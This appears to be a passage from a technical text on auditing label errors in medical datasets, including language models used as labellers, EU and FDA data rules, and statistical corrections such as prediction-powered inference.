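Rechecking a random sample is the simplest way to estimate a collection's error rate. Radiologists rechecked about 30,000 randomly chosen images from ChestX-ray14 for a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, compared the new labels with the original ones for 26,684 of the images. The radiologists saw an opacity that looked like pneumonia in 367 (45%) of the 808 images the labelling program had marked "pneumonia".

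The estimate from 808 images is close to the 50% that Oakden-Rayner found in 50 images under the clinical rule, but far more precise. Its 95% range is about 42% to 49%, compared with about 37% to 63% for the smaller sample. The two standards are not identical, since an opacity can look like pneumonia but have another cause.

Auditors can learn about small groups by checking a fixed number of labels from every group. To estimate the overall error rate, they then have to weight each group's error rate by its share of the data. Suppose they check 150 labels from intensive care and find 45 errors (30%), then check 150 from other wards and find 3 (2%). If intensive care supplies 5% of the data, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2%, or 3.4%. Pooling the 300 labels without weighting would give 16%.

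Auditing labels by group misses problems in groups that nobody thought to separate, or that the records don't identify. The number of labels to check also grows quickly. Checking 300 for each combination of 18 findings, two sexes and three age groups would require 32,400 labels.

### Labels that a trained model doubts

Reviewers find more errors per hour if a model first picks out suspicious labels. Bernhardt and colleagues trained a classifier on the noisy labels and ranked each label by −ln p minus the *entropy* of the classifier's output. Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label, so implausible labels score high. Entropy measures how unsure the classifier is about the image, and subtracting it keeps reviewers from spending time on images that experts would disagree about.

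For example, if the classifier gives a recorded label of "pneumonia" a probability of 2%, the score is about 3.9 − 0.1 = 3.8. If it gives the label 50%, both terms are about 0.69 and the score is 0.

In simulations with the chest X-rays, about 13% of the images started with a wrong label. A basic version of the ranking reached 90% correct labels with a third as many new labels as random choice needed. The researchers left out the entropy term because it made little difference on these images. At best, their methods were four times as effective as random choice.

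Bernhardt and colleagues also tried the method on test labels, using everyday photographs. With 40% of the labels wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored slightly higher than one with 69.9%. Relabelling the most suspicious 10% of the test set made their scores almost equal, and relabelling 20% put the more accurate classifier ahead. They recommend cleaning the test labels before the training labels.

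Consistent errors may go undetected, because the classifier can learn them. Labeller B marked 180 of 200 enlarged hearts in intensive care as normal, and a classifier trained on its labels gives such hearts a 90% probability of being normal. If p is the probability the classifier gives to a heart's assigned label, the 180 wrong labels have a −ln p of 0.1, while the 20 correct ones have 2.3. Reviewers who start with the highest values would spend their time on the correct labels and might never reach the wrong ones. An alert auditor could still notice the problem if reviewers keep finding that flagged labels for one kind of patient are correct, because the classifier has probably learned a wrong pattern for those patients.

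Auditors can't estimate the error rate of the whole collection from suspicious labels alone, so they still need a random sample.

### Comparing labellers

When two labellers disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong, so disagreements are a good place to look for errors. A model can help settle them. *Label Critic* (Bassi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a general-purpose model, Qwen2-VL, to compare pairs of outlines of abdominal organs, drawn on CT scans flattened to resemble X-rays. The model picked the better outline 96.5% of the time. When it judged a single outline as right or wrong, it was correct only 71.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

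The 96.5% figure covers only outlines that differed widely. It also leaves out about 30% of the labels in the two test sets, apparently because the model did not choose or changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the outlines. Bassi and colleagues propose sending those cases to people.

Comparing labellers cannot find errors that all of them make, because those look like agreement.

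### Why reviewers should answer first

Reviewers should record their own answer before they see the labeller's. Otherwise, automation bias can lead them to approve the errors the audit is meant to find. If 10% of the labels are wrong and reviewers accept 40% of the wrong ones, the measured error rate will be 6%. The errors they miss are likely to be the plausible ones, which are also the hardest to find by other means.

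The physicians who rechecked MedCalc-Bench mostly worked without seeing either label, whereas the experts who corrected the MAMA-MIA outlines started from a network's drafts.

Working from scratch takes longer than checking existing labels, nearly three times as long for the larger tumours in the *Merlin Plus* project. A team that can't review everything blind can do so for a random sample. If blind reviewers find errors in 10% of the labels and reviewers who see the existing labels find errors in 6%, the second group is missing about 40% of the errors.

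### The chest CT audit

Yamagishi combined several of these methods to check CT-RATE, a large public collection of chest CT scans and their reports. GPT-5.4 read 24,434 reports and marked each of 18 findings as present or absent, producing 439,812 labels. Its instructions were to count hedged findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent. Its labels matched the existing ones in 96.4% of cases.

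Agreement was much worse for one finding, *lymphadenopathy*, or enlarged lymph nodes, which matters for judging how far a lung cancer has spread. The two sets of labels agreed on it in 79.4% of reports. That may sound acceptable, but most patients don't have the condition, so two labellers who marked patients at random would often agree too. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

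Chance agreement is how often the two labellers would agree if each kept its own share of "present" labels but assigned them at random. For lymphadenopathy, chance agreement calculated from the published figures is about 70.2% and observed agreement was 79.4%, so kappa is (79.4 − 70.2)/(100 − 70.2), or 0.31. Kappa was above 0.8 for each of the other 17 findings. Lymphadenopathy accounted for nearly a third of disagreements, but leaving it out would raise overall agreement only from 96.4% to 97.4%.

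A radiology trainee and a senior radiologist then checked two samples of 100 disputed labels each against the reports. They sided with GPT-5.4 over the existing label in 91 of 99 cases in the lymphadenopathy sample and 72 of 97 in the sample covering the other findings. These counts exclude four cases in which they accepted both labels. Many of the disputes over lymphadenopathy arose because it was unclear what qualified as the finding. Some existing labels seem to have counted any mention of a small lymph node, and others involved abbreviations or negated phrases.

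The agreement figures are possible only if one set of labels recorded lymphadenopathy in about 27% of reports and the other in about 7%. The 27% almost certainly comes from the existing labels, because they counted small nodes. Nearly all the disputes were therefore cases that the existing labels marked "present" and GPT-5.4 marked "absent". The radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 44 of the 50 such cases they reviewed. At that rate, about two-thirds of the collection's "present" labels for lymphadenopathy are wrong, and a classifier trained on them would learn to recognize the condition mostly from patients whose reports describe no enlarged nodes.

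Disputed labels can't show how accurate the undisputed ones are, so the radiologists also labelled 100 randomly chosen reports for all 18 findings. Yamagishi compared their 1,800 answers with the existing labels, the labels from three language models, and the majority vote of those models.

| Labels | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing | 97.6% | 93.8% | 0.923 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 95.1% | 0.940 |
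| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.934 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 0.931 |
| Majority vote | 98.6% | 96.0% | 0.951 |

The improvement is modest. The majority vote was wrong on about 25 of the 1,800 labels and the existing labels on about 43, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower average sensitivity than the existing labels (94.4% versus 96.3%). The sample has only 100 labels per finding, too few to reveal a small problem with any single finding.

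The study does not mention hiding from the radiologists which label came from GPT-5.4. The senior radiologist also reviewed the trainee's answers instead of answering independently. Both radiologists may have deferred somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 91 to 8.

A more basic limit is that the radiologists checked every label against the report and never looked at the scan. If the report's writer left out an enlarged node, "absent" counted as correct. The cleaned labels match the reports better, but they don't fix the mismatch between reports and images, which Fytas and colleagues found to be very large for chest X-rays. Yamagishi did not train a classifier on the cleaned labels, so their effect on downstream models is unknown.

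### Why models agree on wrong answers

A majority vote removes most errors if the voters make different ones. In the sample of 100 reports, GPT-5.4 was wrong on 1.6% of the labels, GPT-5.4 mini on 1.8% and DeepSeek V3.2 on 2.1%. If their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be wrong together on about 0.1% of the labels, or about two of the 1,800. But the majority vote was wrong on about 25 of them.

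The three models made roughly 99 errors in total. A wrong majority requires at least two wrong votes, so at least 50 of those errors fell on the 25 labels that the majority got wrong. About half of the errors, or more, were therefore on labels that another model also got wrong.

There are several possible reasons. All three models followed the same instructions, and two of them come from the same company and could outvote the third. Some reports are ambiguous, and the radiologists may have made some of the "errors" themselves.

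The pattern is not peculiar to radiology, as the earlier comparisons of language models showed. In Gupta and Joshi's review, for example, nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent ones. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, the average of n judges is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

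Adding a fourth or fifth language model therefore helps much less than adding a different kind of evidence. A radiologist who looks at the scan can find what the report left out, and a biopsy or a later scan can also reveal it. An image classifier might help too, but not if its developers trained it on the labels under review.

### Recording where labels came from

When an audit finds a systematic error, someone has to find all the other labels with the same fault. That is easy only if the collection records each label's *provenance*. For a machine-made label, a useful record would include the labeller and its version, the instructions and the document or image it was given, and the date. If a person checked the label, the record should also show whether they saw the machine's answer before making their own judgment.

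Yamagishi notes that the results may depend on the model version, the instructions and the definitions of the labels. If a team keeps a record of these, it can relabel only the affected cases when it discovers a bad instruction. Auditors can also use the record to choose subgroups, for example by checking 300 labels from each version of a labeller. Developers can use it to keep machine-made labels out of their test sets.

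Protein databases have long used evidence codes for similar purposes.

### What the EU rules ask

The EU's AI Act sets data requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, makers must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning training and test data, and for documenting its origin. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of the system's purpose. Makers must also look for harmful biases, especially "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That describes the hospital loops in which a model alters its own future training data.

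The European Commission's *Article 15* deals with such loops more directly. It requires makers of systems that keep learning after going on the market to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the article. Its wording clearly covers a model that updates itself in use, but less clearly covers a new version that a company trains separately on records the old version influenced. Article 10 would still apply to those records.

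Neither article applies to these systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations and simplified the paperwork for smaller companies.

The new dates depend on how the Act classifies a system. According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients. For AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The same delay affects Article 10. The amendment's recitals also provide for the European Commission to limit some requirements where product safety law already gives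 equivalent protection.

### What the US guidance asks

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers applying to sell a device to explain how they collected, processed and annotated the data, and to describe the reference standards for both training and testing. Test data should be independent of the training data, for example by coming from different hospitals, and developers should not have access to it. Makers who use synthetic data should explain how they generated it and why it suits the purpose. This last request may not cover real scans with machine-made labels, which probably don't count as synthetic data.

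The document was still a draft on 2 October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal year 2027. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, after asking for public comments in August on devices that use it (FDA, 2026).

The FDA's separate document on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. In such a plan, a maker describes future changes, such as retraining on new patient records. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. The FDA may not examine each retrained version before hospitals use it, so the best time to ask where the labels in the new records will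 come from is during the review of the plan.

### Whether makers must disclose machine-made labels

None of these rules requires makers to disclose that a machine made their labels. Articles 10 and 15 do not mention machine-made labels, and FDA guidance is not binding. The European Commission's *Annex IV* comes closest. It requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to describe, where relevant, the provenance of the training data and the labelling procedures. The documentation must also explain how the maker used pre-trained systems or tools from other companies, which could include a language model used as a labeller.

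If a program assigned the labels, a maker's full description of its labelling procedure would almost certainly reveal that. But the documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess devices, and the maker does not have to publish it. A hospital may therefore have to ask the maker whether a person or a program labelled the training data.

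## Correcting for wrong labels without relabelling everything

A team that finds errors in an audit rarely has time to relabel the whole collection, but it may not need to. A few hundred expert labels can show how far off the machine-made labels are on average, which is enough to correct an estimate such as the prevalence of a disease. Correcting a model trained on the labels is harder, because the model also depends on which cases are mislabelled.

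### Correcting a prevalence

Suppose a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 14% of 10,000 patients. The flagged patients include 90% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, so if p is the true prevalence, 0.14 = 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p). Solving for p gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

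Here that is 0.09/0.85, or 10.6%.

The corrected prevalence depends heavily on the specificity, because most of the patients are healthy. If the specificity were really 93%, the prevalence would be 8.4%. The correction also becomes unstable when the labeller is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the formula divides by 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the result.

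### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Experts label a random sample that the labeller has also labelled, and the researcher adds the average difference to the machine average:

estimate = machine average + average of (expert label − machine label).

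Suppose experts label 500 more patients and find that 53 are ill. The labeller missed 5 of those 53 and flagged 22 healthy patients, so it counted 17 too many, or 3.4% of the sample. The corrected estimate is 14% − 3.4%, or 10.6%.

The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of

(variance of the differences)/500 + (variance of the machine labels)/10,000.

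The variances are about 0.053 and 0.120, which gives 1.1 percentage points. The table compares this with other ways of using the same labels.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine labels alone | 14% | 0.3 points |
| Expert labels alone | 10.6% | 1.4 points |
| Prevalence correction, with error rates from the 500 patients | 10.6% | 1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.6% | 1.1 points |
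| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 10.6% | 0.9 points |

The estimate from the machine labels alone appears the most precise, but it is off by ten times its standard error. Prediction-powered inference is as precise as about 800 expert labels alone, so the 10,000 machine labels have spared the experts from labelling about 300 more patients. A million more machine labels would lower the standard error only to 1.0, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 expert labels.

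The tuned version, from *PPI++* (2023), starts from the expert average and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the machine averages for the 10,000 patients and the 500. Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine labels, and setting it to 1 gives almost the same result as the original method. In this example the best value is about 0.64. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples the original method is more precise than the prevalence correction, and that for yes-or-no labels the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

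Angelopoulos and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on data sets with known answers by hiding most of the answers. In one test, they asked whether chemical modifications of proteins are more common in disordered regions, using AlphaFold's structures to predict which regions are disordered. The uncorrected predictions greatly overstated the link. With the method, 316 correct labels were enough to establish the link, compared with 799 without the predictions. The method also reduced the number of labels needed to detect deforestation in the Amazon from 35 to 21, but in a test on gene activity in yeast, it reduced the number only from 900 to 764.

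Medical researchers have begun to use the method. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists studies of obesity, multiple sclerosis and Alzheimer's disease. In the obesity study, researchers used body scans of some patients to correct estimates based on height and weight.

### When errors differ between groups

Many studies use labels to compare groups of patients, and a labeller can distort the comparison if it makes more errors in one group than in the other. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a safety study in which a program reads 10,000 patients' notes for adverse reactions to a new antibiotic or an older drug. The table shows their results converted to odds ratios, which are the odds of a reaction with the new drug divided by the odds with the older one.

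| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 2.7 |
| 15% of labels flipped at random | 85% | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the older one | 93.6% | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the older one | 93.8% | 4.2 |

The two more accurate labellers give the worse answers, in opposite directions.

*Design-based supervised learning* corrects this kind of analysis. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced it for regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. It has three steps:

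1. Experts label a sample in which every case had a known chance of selection.
2. A model learns from these cases to predict the expert label from the machine label and other information. It then makes a prediction for every case, including cases held out of its training.
3. For cases with an expert label, the researcher adds (expert label − prediction)/(chance of selection) to the prediction, and then runs the regression on the results.

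If experts label 5% of the records and find a reaction in one where the model predicted 0.3, the corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7/0.05, or 14.3. The corrected labels are right on average even if the predictions are poor, though a single patient's value is meaningless. Experts can also label more of the rare or difficult cases, because dividing by each record's chance of selection corrects for the uneven sampling.

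Mostly accurate labels can still produce wrong estimates if nothing corrects for their errors. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the method on 18 collections of text. In one about misinformation, a language model labelled 78% of the texts correctly, but the uncorrected estimate was off by nine percentage points. With 100 expert labels, the method removed this bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone.

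*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four collections of short texts. Design-based supervised learning did better on average, but its results varied more from one collection to another.

### Labels that reversed a study's conclusion

Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. In a trial of a reading programme for young children, every model's scores showed that the programme improved the children's essays, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. In a study of Russian state television, the human labels had shown that its reports linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad. Labels from two of the eight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B,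 gave the opposite result.

The largest test of this kind also comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. With labels from GPT-4o, the best of the models, researchers would have found a significant effect in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They would have missed 32% of the real effects and found another 4% with the sign reversed.

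These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. Baumann and colleagues counted an effect as real if the human labels gave a p-value below 0.05, so a shift from 0.04 to 0.06 counted as a wrong conclusion, and errors were most common near that threshold. GPT-4o is also far behind the best models of 2026. But some wrong conclusions concerned effects far from the threshold, and labels with an F1 score of 93% could still lead to the wrong conclusion half the time.

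The same study tested corrections and found that they worked less well than the theory suggests. Pooling human and machine labels produced false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real effect. A method related to design-based supervised learning reduced this to about 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more real effects than pooling did. Using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels led to wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases, which was better on average than any method that used the models.

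Missed effects rose partly because the corrections account for uncertainty in the labels, which pooling ignores by treating thousands of unreliable labels as correct. It is more surprising that the corrections did no better than human labels alone, since a well-tuned correction should never do worse in a large enough sample. But with few expert labels, the tuning is uncertain, and Song and colleagues cite a proof that predictions must then exceed a certain quality before they help.

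### Correcting the training of a model

A training program can apply the prevalence correction to each label separately. Let a be the labeller's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to adjust the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, so that its average is the same as with correct labels. With cross-entropy, this amounts to replacing each label y with

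(y − a)/(1 − a − b).

If a is 5% and b is 10%, a "diseased" label changes from 1 to 1.12 and a "no disease" label from 0 to −0.06. With 14% of patients labelled "diseased", the new labels average 10.6%, which equals the corrected prevalence. A large network may memorise these impossible values, so many developers keep the original labels and convert the model's output instead. For a patient the model gives a probability p of disease, the program calculates how often the labeller would flag similar patients, a + (1 − a − b)p, and compares that with the label.

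Both versions mainly correct the probabilities. The AUC may hardly change, because class-dependent errors do little harm to the ranking of patients.

The correction fails when error rates vary but the program uses one average. Labeller B in the earlier example missed 20% of enlarged hearts overall, but 90% of those in intensive care. Correcting for a 20% miss rate multiplies the learned probabilities by 1.25. For enlarged hearts in intensive care, that raises the probability only from 10% to 12.5%, so the classifier still labels them normal. Using the intensive care rate would restore the probability to 100%, but someone would first have to measure that rate.

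*Reweighting* gives less influence to the kinds of label that are most often wrong, though it can't help where every label is wrong. Merdjanovska and colleagues propose it for the types of error in their named-entity study. In intensive care, 20 enlarged hearts are labelled correctly and 180 are labelled "normal". The correct labels would outweigh the wrong ones if each "normal" label counted for less than a ninth as much as each correct one.

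Experts then have to supply correct labels, and a program can choose the cases from which a model would learn the most. *RELEAP* applies this approach to electronic health records. The gains vary between studies. In chest X-ray simulations by Bernhardt and colleagues, choosing suspicious labels cut the number of new labels needed by two thirds. When Baumann and colleagues chose texts by the language model's confidence or its predicted errors, their statistical conclusions were about as reliable as when they chose texts at random.

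Prediction-powered inference can also guide training if the same formula is applied to the loss. The program takes the average loss on the machine labels, then adds the average difference between the loss on expert labels and the loss on machine labels in the expert sample. This suits a regression with a few adjustable numbers, but a large network could memorise 500 expert cases, and the correction would no longer represent other patients.

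### Where the expert labels come from

These corrections need expert labels for cases from the same population as the machine-labelled ones, drawn at random or with known probabilities. Suppose a hospital instead takes its expert labels from patients who happened to have a biopsy, and ill patients were five times as likely as others to have one. About 37% of the biopsied patients would be ill, compared with 10.6% of all patients. The labeller's misses and false alarms would nearly cancel out in this sample, so prediction-powered inference would give an estimate of 14.6% for all patients, which is further from the true figure than the uncorrected estimate.

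The prevalence correction would still give 10.6%, because it uses sensitivity measured only among ill patients and specificity measured only among healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on this correction partly because it works despite such differences between samples. But the correction would also fail if the biopsied patients had more obvious disease, because the labeller's sensitivity would then look too high.

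The labeller must also not have been trained on the expert labels used to correct it, or its errors will look smaller than they are. Song and colleagues tested this with house prices, training a model on 2,000 homes and reusing half of them for the correction. For two of the quantities they estimated, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only about half the time. Developers often can't rule out this overlap with a commercial language model, because they don't know what it was trained on.

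### Too few experts in each group

A correction that is right on average across all patients can be wrong for each group. Suppose 20% of patients have an adverse reaction to either of two drugs, but the labeller misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of those to the old one. The labelled rates are then 15% and 19.8%. Adding the average error of 2.6 points to both gives 17.6% and 22.4%, which leaves the false difference of 4.8 points unchanged. Correcting each group separately gives 20% for both, but requires enough expert labels in each group. A random sample of 500 patients might include only 25 in intensive care. If the labeller misses a disease in 30% of those 25, the standard error of that 30% is about nine percentage points.

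Errors can also depend on the outcome a study measures. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to find remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings and compared their pay with that of other jobs. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it found, so the labels understated the pay gap by nearly 40%. About two-thirds of this bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many. A correction based only on error rates would therefore have left much of the bias. Farahat instead compared the model's labels with checked ones within groups of similar jobs and based the correction directly on the differences.

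### When the experts are wrong

An expert sample corrects the machine labels towards the experts' answers, whether or not those are right. If experts miss a share m of ill patients and wrongly flag a share f of healthy ones, the corrected prevalence will be

(1 − m)p + f(1 − p),

a version of a formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). If the true prevalence is 10.6% and experts make random errors on 10% of patients, the result is 18.5%. That is much further from the truth than the labeller's uncorrected 14%, because the experts make more mistakes than the labeller does. More expert labels of the same quality would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

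Errors in expert labels also reduce the benefit of correcting a model. *LUCID* (2026) uses 1,000 expert labels to measure and correct the bias in a language model's judgements of reasoning steps. Accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points with the original labels, but by only 2.6 points when 10% of them were flipped at random.

If the experts' own error rates are known, the prevalence correction can also be applied to their labels. Measuring those rates requires a better reference standard, such as a biopsy or a CT scan, for at least some of the patients.
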